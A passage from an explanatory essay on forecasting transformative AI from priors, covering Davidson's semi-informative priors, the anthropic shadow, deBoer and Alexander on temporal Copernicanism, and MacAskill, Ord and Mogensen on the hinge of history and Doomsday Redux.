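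So you can derive Gott's forecast without assuming that anyone is a random observer, and the derivation doesn't require people who ask about AI timelines to be spread evenly over the history of the field. But the agreement between the rules is no reason to trust the forecast, because both start from the same prior, which is hard to defend.

### What is wrong with a 50 per cent start

Laplace's rule would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50 per cent chance of building AGI in the first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten. If each trial were a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure would have been 99 per cent. People already knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast.

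Davidson argues that 70 years of failure haven't corrected the mistake, because under Laplace's rule those failures are the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year. Someone who also expected the problem to be hard before anyone tried it should be more doubtful today. Similarly, nobody would guess that a month-old building has an even chance of coming down within another month, because most buildings last much longer than that.

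His solution is to keep Laplace's method but let the forecaster choose the starting opinion. This takes four inputs:

- **A trial** is an amount of effort that might have produced AGI, such as a year of research.
- **The start date** is when failures begin to count as evidence, normally 1956.
- **The first-trial probability** is the chance you would have given the first trial before it began.
- **The number of virtual successes** measures how firmly you hold that opinion. The higher it is, the less each failure changes your mind.

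If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures

P(next trial succeeds) = 1/(N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1. If you start with a probability of 1/100 and then see 50 failures, your probability falls to 1/150 with one virtual success (v = 1), to 1/600 with a tenth of one, and only to 1/105 with ten. Davidson thinks the fall to 1/600 is too large and the fall to 1/105 too small, so he recommends a v between 0.5 and 1.

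His best guess for the first-trial probability is 1/300. With one virtual success, this implies an even chance of AGI within 299 years of 1956. After 70 years without AGI, the probability for the next year is 1/370, and the chance of AGI within ten years is 1 − 369/379, or 2.6 per cent. This is about a fifth of what Laplace's rule gives, and nearly all of the difference comes from the 1956 prior.

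### A reference class of technologies

To choose the first-trial probability, Davidson looks at how long people have taken to do comparable things. He uses four reference classes, whose members are technologies or problems instead of observers:

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | More than 1/3,000; perhaps 1/300, or 1/50 if you are optimistic | Most |
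| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Less than 1/100, perhaps less than 1/300 | Weakly |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Less than 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The top row relies on a list of 11 scientific and technological successes, which took a median of 75 years. Davidson admits that this list leaves out fields that failed, and he tries to allow for this in the 1/300 figure. The second row is a check on the method. If the same reasoning predicted several revolutions per decade when applied to every ambitious technology, its probabilities must be too high. The conjectures have the best data, but proving a theorem is not much like building AGI.

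A reference class of ambitious research projects is better than one of observers because you can examine the projects. If two people disagree about how often such projects succeed, they can collect more cases, but no amount of evidence will settle whether they themselves are random samples from all humans or from all observers.

Davidson's method also addresses a problem with Gott's rule, which gives the same forecast for AI and a reactionless space engine if people have worked on them for equally long. His method assigns a lower first-trial probability to a project that most experts think is impossible, and gives some weight to the possibility that it will never succeed.

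But choosing the first-trial probability still involves a lot of judgement. Davidson's preferred range runs from 1/1,000 to 1/100, which, as of 2020, gave a 1.5 to 8.9 per cent chance of AGI by 2036.

The start date matters much less, provided each year is weighted by its technological progress. People have arguably wanted to automate their work since ancient times, so you could count failures from 5000 BC. With the weighting, the seven millennia before 1956 amount to only 139 modern years, and including them lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2 to 3.1 per cent, given a first-trial probability of 1/300. Without it, a year in the Bronze Age counts as much as a year of modern research, and the chance falls to about 0.2 per cent.

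### Davidson's forecast of 2021

A calendar year is a crude unit, since far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1 per cent increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI, and as a 1 per cent increase in the computing power used for the largest training run. The table shows his probability of AGI by 2036 under each definition, given that there was no AGI by the end of 2020.

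| Trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more training compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The researcher-year figures are higher because AI has grown unusually fast. Davidson assumed that the calendar-year forecast was right for a field growing at 4.3 per cent a year, the long-run average for American research. He estimated that AI research was growing at about 11 per cent, which meant more trials each year. Computing power has grown much faster still.

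He uses percentage increases because he doesn't know even the order of magnitude of the effort AGI requires. He also tried counting each researcher-year as one trial. If the field grows exponentially, that version gives AGI the same chance of arriving in the next year even after a thousand years of failure. Gott's rule has the same defect when you apply it to total research or total computing power, which is why it gave such short timelines.

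Davidson combined the three definitions, gave some weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible, and reduced the weight of any version under which AGI was likely before 2020. His central estimates were an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036 (range 1 to 18 per cent) and 20 per cent by 2100 (range 5 to 35 per cent).

He concluded that decades of failure are weak evidence against AGI arriving soon. To get a probability of AGI by 2036 well below 5 per cent, you would need to have expected, before research began, that AGI would take many hundreds of years. The failures are mainly evidence against very optimistic initial expectations.

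### What the reviewers said

Davidson published several academic reviews with the report. One reviewer called it the most serious attempt at the question they had seen, but wouldn't have bet money on its conclusions. Their main complaint, which resembled Weatherson's about Dr. Evil, was that a single probability doesn't show whether you know a coin is fair or know nothing about it, and that forecasting AGI is much more like the second case.

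Davidson's reply gives an example of why this matters. Suppose that funding safety research is worth 3 if AGI is near and nothing if it is far away, while not funding it is worth 1 either way. AGI is far away in four of five equally credible forecasts. Funding is then worth 3/5 on average, less than the 1 from not funding, so you shouldn't fund the research if you want the highest average value. But if you want to limit how much you could regret your choice, you should fund it, because you could lose at most 1 by funding it and 2 by not funding it. Blending the five forecasts into one probability hides the information required for the second way of deciding.

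The same reviewer objected that the chance of success is not constant. If AGI takes three breakthroughs, each one should change the forecast, and so should a government that turns against AI research. Davidson tested versions in which researchers have to complete several independent tasks. Adding tasks raised the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2 per cent with one task to 6.9 per cent with a hundred. This happened because he kept the chance of success in the first century the same, so making early success harder moved some of that chance to later decades.

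This result depends on not knowing how many tasks remain. Under Laplace's rule, if you knew that three independent tasks were all still unsolved after 64 years, the chance of finishing all three by 2036 would fall from 20 per cent to 0.8 per cent. The reviewer therefore has a point, because the method deliberately ignores how much is left to do, which is what forecasters most want to know.

*Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opens with a complaint about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions through the text. A harsher LessWrong commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an illustrated guide to the report, said that it makes no sense to talk about a clear-cut "first trial", let alone to give it a probability that affects all later ones, and called the method useless. That goes too far, because anyone who expects AGI to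 take decades or centuries already has a rough opinion about such a probability, and the formula makes it explicit.

### How the forecast looks in 2026

Davidson also calculated that if there was no AGI by 2025, his forecast for the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8 to 4.6 per cent. Because 2025 has passed without AGI, the evidence his method allows now makes AGI by 2036 look less likely than it did in 2021.

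Most other evidence has shifted toward earlier AGI. Tests of the models show progress that can't be seen from the mere absence of AGI, which was as true of 1976 as it is of 2026. In 2021 Davidson warned that his figures for the next few years were probably too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. The same kind of evidence, such as the length of the software tasks that models can complete, now suggests that his figures are too low. Even the data on mathematical conjectures comes from a time when only people solved them.

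His assumptions about computing power also turned out to be cautious. In his central case, spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2036 and computation would become 100 times cheaper. Together, these changes would allow a training run with about 20,000 times as much computation as that of GPT-3, the largest model in 2020. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI reports in *Trends in AI*, that increase takes just over six years, so it has already happened.

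Another model that Davidson considered shows how much this matters. It assumes that AGI will probably need between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ computing operations. The lower figure is roughly the computation needed to run a human brain for two weeks, and the upper one is an estimate of all the computation in animals' nervous systems during evolution. The requirement is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range between them, and there is a 20 per cent chance that it exceeds the upper figure.

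Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations. If training compute has grown fivefold a year since then, researchers have now covered nearly seven of the 20 steps, and each further step has about a 5.5 per cent chance of producing AGI. Ten more years at the same growth rate would add seven steps and give a nearly 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. If training compute only doubles each year from now on, the chance is about one in six.

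For the same ten years, this approach gives 2.6 per cent if you count calendar years and up to 40 per cent if you count computing power. As with Gott's rule, the best reason to count computing power comes from evidence about how AI works, which the person in isolation doesn't have.

### If AGI would have left no one to notice

So far, we have counted each year without AGI as evidence that AGI is hard to build. But if AGI would have killed everyone, nobody could look back on a year in which it arrived, so perhaps we shouldn't learn anything from the fact that it hasn't arrived.

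Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) raised this worry about asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars in *Anthropic Shadow*. They argued that people who estimate such risks from the historical record will systematically underestimate them, because the worst events leave no one to keep a record. Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark had earlier argued that if intelligent life takes 4.6 billion years to evolve, Earth's survival for that long doesn't let us confidently reject even the idea that something sterilises a typical region of space every thousand years.

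Suppose the yearly risk of a fatal AGI is either 1 or 10 per cent, and you initially think these are equally likely. Ten years pass and everyone is still alive. The chance of this was 90.4 per cent (0.99¹⁰) at the lower risk and 34.9 per cent (0.9¹⁰) at the higher one. By ordinary reasoning, your survival favours the lower risk by 2.6 to 1, so you should now be 72 per cent confident in it.

SIA gives the same answer. If a thousand planets all face the same annual risk, about 904 of them survive the decade when the risk is 1 per cent, and about 349 when it is 10 per cent. People in your position are therefore about 2.6 times as common if the risk is low.

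SSA can give a different answer if your reference class contains only the people alive at the end of the decade. All of them have seen ten years without a fatal AGI, whichever risk is correct, so seeing this yourself is no evidence about the risk and the odds stay even. (If there is only one planet, you also have to take it for granted that somebody survived.) But if the class includes everyone who was alive at the *start* of the decade, SSA also favours the lower risk by 2.6 to 1, so the anthropic shadow appears only if you leave out the people who died.

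### Does the shadow exist?

Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that a record of survival can be evidence of low risk even though only survivors can observe it. He compares two studies of the Mediterranean diet. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who follow the diet, the fact that none of them died of a heart attack before the age of 100 is no evidence for the diet. But if the researcher picks ten young people at random and they all live to 100 on the diet, this is good evidence for it. Both studies end with ten centenarians, but the first is uninformative because the researcher chose them for having survived.

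Believers in the shadow think we are like the first group, since only a planet that survived could have people on it asking the question. Thomas replies by imagining Jack, who lives on Earth, where supervolcanoes might have killed everyone, and Jill, who studies Earth's history from the safety of Mars. Jill could have discovered that life on Earth had ended, so she can clearly treat its survival as evidence that the risk is low. Jack knows everything about Earth that Jill knows. They differ only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, which is irrelevant to the risk from volcanoes.

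He also explains where the original argument goes wrong. In an example from Ćirković and colleagues, each period has a 50 per cent chance of a supereruption, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving each eruption. Most histories with many eruptions end in extinction, so survivors will typically see eruptions in only one period in 11. The true rate is 5.5 times the rate they observe.

If we observe a rate of one in 11, we should not multiply it by 5.5, as the following example shows. Suppose that we look back over 22 periods and find two eruptions, both of which humanity survived. Is the true chance of an eruption per period 1/2 or 1/11?

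1. Humanity's survival through all 22 periods favours 1/11 by about 79,000 to 1, because people would almost certainly have died out if eruptions were that common.
2. Given that we survived, finding exactly two eruptions favours 1/2 by about 15 to 1. This is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe.
3. Together, the evidence favours 1/11 by about 5,000 to 1.

You would get the same result if you ignored the danger and just counted the eruptions. The argument for an anthropic shadow uses the second step but omits the first. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also argues that we shouldn't adjust our estimates for the effect, though its author was "extremely uncertain".

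Defenders of the anthropic shadow can reply that survivors who trust their own records will, on average, underestimate the danger. This is true, but the average covers only survivors and doesn't show what one group of survivors should conclude from its record. Defending the doomsday argument on the grounds that most people who bet according to it would win has a similar weakness.

Thomas has the better argument, though he acknowledges that his conclusion depends on the disputed principle that your beliefs should normally match the chances you know. He also used that principle against the doomsday argument. Someone who accepts SSA may reject it, but to get the anthropic shadow they also need a reference class in which everyone is sure to have survived, and with such a class they can't learn anything from survival. Bostrom rejected the narrowest reference class for much the same reason.

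### What it would change about AI dates

Even if the shadow is real, it makes little difference to a sensible forecast of AGI. At most, it cancels the evidence from past failures. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, ignoring all 70 failures raises the chance of AGI in the next ten years from 2.6 to 3.2 per cent. Under Laplace's rule, ignoring them raises the chance from 12.3 to 91 per cent, but only because that rule starts with such a high probability and needs the failures to lower it.

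The shadow also requires AGI to kill everyone quickly. If people instead had an even chance of surviving its arrival, some survivors would remember it, so the fact that we don't would be evidence of a lower risk. In the example with yearly risks of 1 and 10 per cent, even SSA with a reference class of only survivors would favour the lower figure by about 1.8 to 1.

We can judge how close earlier researchers came to AGI from the computers they had, without relying on the fact that we survived. The price of computation fell by a factor of about 100 billion between 1956 and 2020, and nobody seriously thinks that humanity was lucky to get through the 1970s without AGI. Once we know what hardware existed in the distant past, our survival adds no further evidence about how close AGI was then. A dangerous AGI might be less fanciful in the last few years, but we can examine the models from those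 years directly.

In *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, the blogger akarlin (2025) uses the anthropic shadow to predict the future. The essay supposes that most observer-moments belong to histories in which civilisation survives, so we are probably in one of those. It concludes that if AGI is close and very dangerous, something will probably delay it by years or decades. The essay's main candidates are an AI-linked bioterrorist attack and a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, which would cut off the supply of advanced chips.

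This argument differs from the original, which implies only that the past should reassure us less. It also conflicts with the doomsday argument, which counts against futures with vast numbers of people. The essay avoids this conflict by supposing that future beings will remember or simulate our time, so that surviving histories contain many more moments like this one. It offers no independent evidence that they will, and it explicitly assumes that the reasoning is valid for the sake of the hypothesis.

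One commenter compared the idea to believing that a God-given psychic power protects civilisation from extinction. Turchin, who is more sympathetic to anthropic arguments, objected that the delay would have to be long enough for the people living after the war to greatly outnumber everyone who lived before it. He thought this would take about a thousand years at roughly our present level of civilisation. A delay of five years would, in his view, be too short.

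## Whether our own time is too special to see transformative AI

If transformative AI arrives in the next few decades, people alive today will live through one of the biggest events in human history. Some people think this is a reason to doubt that it will arrive so soon. They argue that few lifetimes contain a turning point, so ours probably doesn't. You can make this argument without knowing how long people have worked on AI or what they have achieved.

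The essayist Freddie deBoer used this argument against people who expect AI to transform the world. The philosopher William MacAskill developed a more careful version while asking whether altruists should spend their money now or save it.

### One lifetime in 300,000 years

*The Temporal Copernican Principle* (deBoer, 2024) criticises the historian Yuval Noah Harari for insisting that AI will soon bring about the most consequential revolution in history. Modern humans have existed for about 250,000 years, and deBoer supposes that they will last another 50,000 and that Harari will live to 100. He argues that Harari's life is unlikely to overlap with the most important period of all, because it would cover only about 0.33 per cent of human existence. The correct figure is 0.033 per cent, or one part in 3,000, so deBoer's error makes his case look ten times weaker than it is.

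Copernicus taught people not to assume the Earth is at the centre of the universe, and deBoer thinks we should likewise assume we don't live in a particularly important period. He allows that we might, but says showing it would take extraordinary evidence, especially since people naturally overrate the importance of their own time.

Alexander, in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, first applies the principle to the past. He thinks humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in 1983, when a Soviet warning system wrongly reported an American missile attack and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. That was only 41 years before deBoer wrote. The recent date is not an amazing coincidence, because close calls are not equally likely in every century. Nobody had nuclear weapons in 184,500 BC.

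Alexander then distinguishes three kinds of event, loosely following the philosopher Toby Ord. The kinds differ in what their events are spread evenly over. The same choice led to the very different dates for AI under Gott's rule.

| Spread evenly over | Example | Chance that the biggest one so far falls in your lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | The largest asteroid strike | 0.03% |
| People | The birth of the greatest playwright | 7% |
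| Technological and economic progress | The most important invention | About 15% |

deBoer's calculation is right for asteroids. The 7 per cent is the share of all humans so far who are alive now, a figure that deBoer himself gives. Alexander thinks the bottom row is the right one for nuclear weapons, global warming and AI.

The 15 per cent is a rough estimate. Alexander prefers to count growth proportionally, because an increase from 10 bushels of corn to 100 matters more than one from 10,000 to 10,100. World output grew from about $40 trillion to $120 trillion a year during deBoer's life, which is two thirds of all growth in absolute terms but about 20 per cent in proportional terms. The same proportional calculation for productivity gives 15 per cent.

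The share of proportional growth that falls within deBoer's lifetime depends on where you start counting. If a threefold increase is a fifth of the total, output must have grown about 240-fold, from roughly $500 billion a year. If you start instead with a few million hunter-gatherers producing $2 billion worth of goods a year, output has grown 60,000-fold and his lifetime accounts for only a tenth of the growth, which is still 300 times deBoer's figure.

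To get from inventions to AI, Alexander uses the economist Robin Hanson's definition of the singularity as an economic change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. There have been two of those, so he doubles the 15 per cent and gets a prior of about 30 per cent for another in our lifetime. This step is shakier than the others because the 15 per cent describes how past progress was distributed, and we already know that neither revolution fell in deBoer's lifetime. Applying it to the future assumes that the next lifetime will bring as much progress as the last one and that revolutions will keep coming at the same rate per unit of progress.

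Alexander is less sure about the apocalypse. If it came tomorrow, 7 per cent of all the humans who ever lived would have been alive to see it, so finding yourself among them would be no more surprising than having been born in North America. But he recognises that 7 per cent isn't the probability that an apocalypse will come. Humanity might last for millions of years, and the final generation would then be a tiny fraction of the total. He suspects that the doomsday argument could be used to estimate that probability, and guesses 7 per cent again. The simple version of that argument, applied to birth ranks, gave 8 per cent by 2100, but it also depends on an assumption about how likely each total population was to begin with.

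### deBoer's rejoinder

In *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, deBoer repeats that we are by definition more likely to live in ordinary times than extraordinary ones. He adds that, on Alexander's reasoning, people in the 1810s, 1860s or 1910s had as much reason to think their own times were extraordinary.

deBoer himself argues that life changed far more between about 1870 and 1970 than it has since. An American who jumped from 1910 to 1960 would find plumbing, electric light, refrigerators, cars and antibiotics nearly everywhere, and infant mortality down from about 15 per cent to 2.6. Someone who jumped from 1960 to 2010 would find better versions of the same things, and infant mortality down to 0.6 per cent. If he is right, anyone who applied the temporal Copernican principle in 1870 would have dismissed the changes that were about to happen.

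deBoer has a better argument in the same essay. If growth has already slowed since 1970, he says, it may slow further, and charts that show progress climbing smoothly towards a superhuman future are misleading. This is ordinary evidence about the world, and it would count against rapid change even if humanity were only 500 years old. It doesn't count for much against AI in particular. Alexander's 15 per cent already allows for the slowdown in productivity, and most AI forecasters rely on trends in computing power and in what the models can do.

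### Living after the invention of computers

Nobody could have built AI before there were computers. In deBoer's example, this rules out almost all of the 250,000 years behind us. If you spread the probability of AI's arrival evenly over the remaining 50,000 years, the next century gets 0.2 per cent, six times as much as if you spread it over all 300,000.

That is still tiny, but now it depends entirely on the assumption that AI is as likely to arrive in the year 40,000 as in 2040. Inventions seldom arrive that way, because inventors tend to use a new component as soon as they have it. The Wright brothers flew 27 years after Nikolaus Otto built the first practical four-stroke engine. Someone who knew about the engine but thought the first flight equally likely in any of the next 50,000 years would have put the chance of it happening within 27 years at about one in 2,000.

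Suppose you instead apply Gott's rule starting from the first electronic computers, about 80 years ago. The chance of AI in the next century is then 100/180, or 56 per cent. Gott's rule is a poor guide to AI too, so this figure isn't reliable. But the two calculations use the same fact about when you live, and their answers differ by a factor of nearly 300. The long history of humanity before computers gives no reason to prefer either calculation.

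A prior also has to be updated on the evidence. Alexander points out that the probability of being born in Los Angeles is only 0.05 per cent, but if you can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward, you should be nearly certain that you were born there. One of deBoer's readers made the same point about aircraft. Only about one departure in ten million ends with the loss of the plane, but that rate shouldn't reassure a passenger who has just seen a wing come off.

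### What is left of the warning about self-importance

deBoer asks people who expect great changes to consider how much of their belief comes from a need to feel that their times, and so they themselves, are important. This part of his case doesn't rely on the 300,000 years, and it is worth taking seriously.

People have felt this way before. MacAskill quotes Li Si, an adviser in ancient China who urged the king of Qin to conquer his rivals because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". In 1798 the economist Thomas Malthus wrote that many able men thought they were "touching on a period big with the most important changes". Pablo Stafforini includes the passage in *hinge of history*, a collection of quotations.

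Qin did go on to unify China, and Malthus was writing near the beginning of the industrial revolution, so these examples are less embarrassing than they look. People can also fail to notice that their time is unusual. According to Gwern's *Newton's System of the World and Comets*, Isaac Newton believed that comets regularly caused apocalypses, after which new intelligent species repopulated the solar system, and he supported this with a mistaken anthropic argument. He saw that many important inventions were recent, but took this as a sign that humanity was young and still catching up, not that anything unusual had begun.

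The warning against thinking our own time is special is a reason to discount the feeling that it is, and the testimony of people who gain from saying so, but not to discount measurements. For example, the length of the software tasks an AI model can finish doesn't depend on anyone's wish to be important.

deBoer has since found a better way to express his doubts. As Arnold Kling reports in *AI and the Economy*, he has offered Alexander a bet that the economy will stay basically normal through February 2029, judged by things like unemployment, output and wages. The bet has a date, and both men can look up the result.

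### MacAskill's prior

The phrase "hinge of history" comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought the next few centuries would be the most important ever. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, a 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, MacAskill doubted this for reasons like deBoer's, but defined the claim more precisely. He counts one time as more influential than another if you would rather give an extra unit of resources to an altruist living at the first time than at the second, to use directly rather than invest. A time's influence therefore depends on both the opportunities available and people's knowledge of how to use them.

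MacAskill's practical concern was whether to give now or later. At a return of 5 per cent above inflation, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so it makes sense to wait unless the present offers unusually good opportunities.

Many of the people MacAskill was addressing think it does, for one of two reasons. Some believe we live in a "time of perils", when humanity can destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to avoid it. Others expect a "value lock-in", in which whoever controls the first superintelligent AI, or the AI itself, settles the values that govern the rest of history.

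MacAskill argued that if civilisation lasts for n centuries, the prior probability that ours is the most influential is 1/n. This follows from SSA, because exactly one of the n centuries is the most influential. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020) restated the argument in terms of people. If a trillion trillion people will live, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, about the same as being dealt three royal flushes in a row. If only a hundred trillion people will live, the chance is still just one in 100 million.

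Raising a probability from one in 100 million to 10 per cent requires evidence about 10 million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance gives a factor of about 3. The case for a value lock-in consists mostly of informal arguments, and MacAskill doesn't think they can be millions of times stronger than a good trial.

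MacAskill also calls the claim "fishy". Any order in which you deal a shuffled pack of cards is extremely unlikely, and you still believe what you see. But if the cards come out in perfect order, you suspect that nobody shuffled them, because that would explain the order much better. Similarly, if you seem to live at the most important time ever, faulty reasoning may be the better explanation. The 2019 post estimates that perhaps one century in a hundred would look like the hinge of history to people living in it, even though it wasn't. Seeming to live at the hinge then raises the probability that you do by a factor of at most 100, so a prior of one in 100,000 rises to at most one in 1,000.

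### Dividing before you average

Nobody knows n, so a single probability has to be an average over its possible values. MacAskill's post originally did this in the wrong order. It assumed a 0.01 per cent chance that civilisation lasts a trillion years, which gives an expected future of at least a million centuries, and concluded that the prior was one in a million.

A simpler case shows the mistake. Let N be the number of centuries, and suppose it is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000,000. The right way is to work out the probability for each length and then average:

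E(1/N) = 1/2 × 1/10 + 1/2 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 5%

The post averaged the lengths first:

1/E(N) = 1 ÷ 500,005 ≈ 0.0002%

The first answer must be right. There is an even chance that history has only ten centuries, and if it does, you have a one-in-ten chance of living in the top one. That gives 5 per cent before you consider the long future. If you average the lengths first, the million centuries almost entirely determine the average, so you lose the contribution of the short future, which accounts for nearly all of the probability.

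Mogensen (2022) applies this to people in *The hinge of history hypothesis*. If there is just a 10 per cent chance that the present generation is the last, the prior probability of being among the million most influential people from now on is at least ten trillion times MacAskill's figure of one in a million trillion.

MacAskill corrected the post in 2020 and narrowed the question to whether we live at the most influential time *and* have an enormous future ahead of us. In the example with 10 or 1,000,000 centuries, the probability of both is 0.00005 per cent.

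Mogensen objects that MacAskill's version is a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit thought our time was important because humanity might not survive it. If we knew MacAskill's version was true, we would know that humanity survives, and preventing extinction would not be urgent.

That complaint about the definition is fair, but it doesn't refute the argument. Suppose you are sure that AI will decide the whole future in our lifetimes, and you give humanity a 10 per cent chance of surviving and filling the galaxy. You must then also give MacAskill's narrower claim about 10 per cent. If the prior for that claim really is one in a million trillion, 10 per cent is hard to justify. So it matters whether 1/n is the right prior for a long future.

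### A prior that declines over time

Ord replied in the comments under MacAskill's post that the probability of extinction or a permanent lock-in of values should be highest at the start and decline from there. Each can happen only once, so if it happens early, it can't happen later.

As an illustration, Ord applied Laplace's rule of succession to the roughly 2,000 centuries that humans have existed without such an event, which gives a chance of about one in 2,000 for this century. A different starting assumption, which favours very high and very low underlying rates, halves this. But Ord thinks it is better to count people than centuries. He estimates that a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive today, so the chance becomes 5 per cent, or 2.5 per cent with the other assumption. Modest evidence could raise either figure above 10 per cent.

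MacAskill replied that Ord's probabilities don't add up to 1. Suppose you know that only three people will ever live. Laplace's rule gives the first a probability of 1/2 of being the most influential, the second 1/3 if it wasn't the first, and the third 1/4 if it was neither. The total is

1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4) = 3/4

but one of the three has to be the most influential. By the same rule, the first human should have thought it an even bet that nobody stronger would ever live.

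Ord answered that he wouldn't use the rule for just any superlative. The two of them are estimating different things. Somebody must be the most influential person, so the probabilities across all people have to add up to 1. A lock-in of values might never happen, and the missing quarter is the chance that it doesn't. Ord's question is more relevant to AI, because the arrival of AI is also an event that may never happen.

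A worse problem with his prior, which he admits, is that Laplace's rule sets the initial probability far too high, as it did for the researchers at Dartmouth. It implies that humanity had only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without such an event. Ord suggested choosing a more sensible initial probability for each kind of event, which is roughly what Davidson did for AGI.

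MacAskill's prior also fits the past poorly. As another commenter pointed out, someone who thought an event equally likely at any point in an enormous future would have found it absurdly unlikely that humans would reach the Moon within their first million years. A third commenter mixed simple patterns, some rising over time and some falling, and got a 2 per cent chance that the most influential moment comes in the next ten centuries, which is far below Ord's figure and far above MacAskill's.

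### Being early is the surprising part

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thinks MacAskill is right that our position is strange but wrong about why. Suppose a trillion trillion people will ever live. The chance that a random one of them is among the first 100 billion is one in 10 trillion. If a tenth of those 100 billion live in the most important century, the chance of being one of them is one in 100 trillion. So nearly all of the improbability comes from living so early, and living in the most important century as well is only ten times less likely.

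But if humanity has a long future, we are early. Anyone who accepts this has already accepted the part that is hardest to believe, and ordinary evidence can easily overcome a factor of ten. It is also reasonable to think that early times are important, because a single disaster can kill everyone while there are few people and they all live on one planet, but not after their descendants have spread across the galaxy.

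Shlegeris concludes that if you are suspicious of being special, you should doubt that you are early, rather than doubt that early people have much influence. The future might be short, or you might live in a simulation or be badly confused. He also notices that the argument undermines MacAskill's advice to save. If money grows 17,000-fold in 200 years, early people can become enormously influential by investing it, and a random person is very unlikely to be one of them.

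MacAskill accepts SIA, which cancels the doomsday argument and so removes the suspicion about being early. That leaves us treating ourselves as a random draw from everyone in a long history, including people who live a million years from now. But we know that we aren't among those people, and MacAskill's counterarguments show how much difference this makes. The world economy is growing by about 3.5 per cent a year. Even at 2 per cent, after 10,000 years it would produce 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy, so growth this fast must be brief. MacAskill says that if you think there is even a 10 per cent chance that the most influential time falls in a period of very fast growth, you should assign at least a 10 per cent chance to it falling in the present 10,000 years. Spread evenly, that is 0.1 per cent per century, which is ten million times what each century would get from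 an even spread over ten billion centuries.

After considering such arguments, MacAskill gave his own estimate in 2019 as between 0.1 and 1 per cent. This isn't negligible, and it is based much more on facts about our time than on the prior.

MacAskill has another argument, which doesn't assume that we are a random draw from all people. People's ability to do good has grown with their knowledge, so it will probably keep growing. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches summoned storms and had never heard of most of the dangers we worry about, and would have done better to pass money on to us than to spend it. We should expect our descendants to think the same of us. Mogensen replies that this argument implies we are the most influential people so far, which is very unlikely for a random draw from everyone who has lived. At least 100 billion people have lived, so the chance of being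 among the million most influential is at most one in 100,000. If evidence can overcome those odds, a low prior is not decisive.

### Doomsday Redux

In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen had already turned this kind of reasoning into a new argument for expecting extinction, called Doomsday Redux. If you are unlikely to be among the most important people ever, you should favour shorter futures, in which your importance is less remarkable.

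Importance here means the largest difference that any action open to you could make to the total value of human history, in expectation and on your evidence. You don't have to succeed, or even try. The argument then makes these assumptions:

- We live in a time of perils, after which humanity is either extinct or almost completely safe.
- People alive during the perils can affect which of these happens, and nobody before or after them is as important.
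- There are 10 billion such people, whether humanity ends after 100 billion people or after 100 trillion.
- You should reason as a random draw from all humans, as SSA requires.

In the short history, 10 per cent of people are as important as you, compared with 0.01 per cent in the long one. You are therefore a thousand times more likely to be this important if the short history is true. If you began 95 per cent confident in the long history, your confidence should fall to 1.9 per cent. These are the same numbers as in the argument from birth rank.

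Mogensen rejects that earlier argument because "I am here now" screens off your birth rank, but claims that it doesn't screen off your importance. You can't deduce from being here now that you are more important than the people who will exist only if history is long. SIA can't help either, because its preference for the larger population already cancels the evidence that you are here now, and using it again would be double counting.

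You can't deduce your importance from being here, but evidence can be new and still be irrelevant. In the coin toss with ten people or a thousand, suppose you already know that you are in one of the first ten rooms, and that room 3 has the only blue door however the coin landed. Then you see that your door is blue. You couldn't have deduced this, but it isn't evidence about how the coin landed, because your chance of having the blue door was one in ten either way.

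Importance works the same way under Mogensen's assumptions. Being here now already tells you that you are one of the 100 billion people who exist in both histories, and the same 10 billion of them are important whether history is short or long. So your importance had a 10 per cent chance either way, and learning of it shouldn't change your confidence in either history. That leaves only one thousandfold shift, which SIA cancels. Counting directly gives the same result. Both histories contain 10 billion people as important as you, so SIA leaves you 95 per cent confident in the long one.

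Someone who accepts SSA and rejects SIA does get Mogensen's conclusion, but she had it already from being here now.

Mogensen also looks for ways to avoid the conclusion. One is that the danger never goes away, so we aren't unusual. But if the risk of extinction stays at 15 per cent a century, humanity has less than an even chance of lasting 450 years and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting 3,000, which is hardly a better conclusion. Another is that we have almost no influence over the risk, perhaps because anything we do has little effect once it passes through the world's institutions. Then we aren't especially important, and there is nothing to explain. Mogensen leans towards this answer, but it wouldn't help the woman who rejects SIA, because she is just as early in a long history whether or not she can influence it.

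### Importance and dates

Doomsday Redux doesn't require AI, since the perils could come from nuclear weapons or engineered diseases. To get a date for transformative AI from it, you have to also assume that AI ends the perils, and the result then depends on how you describe yourself.

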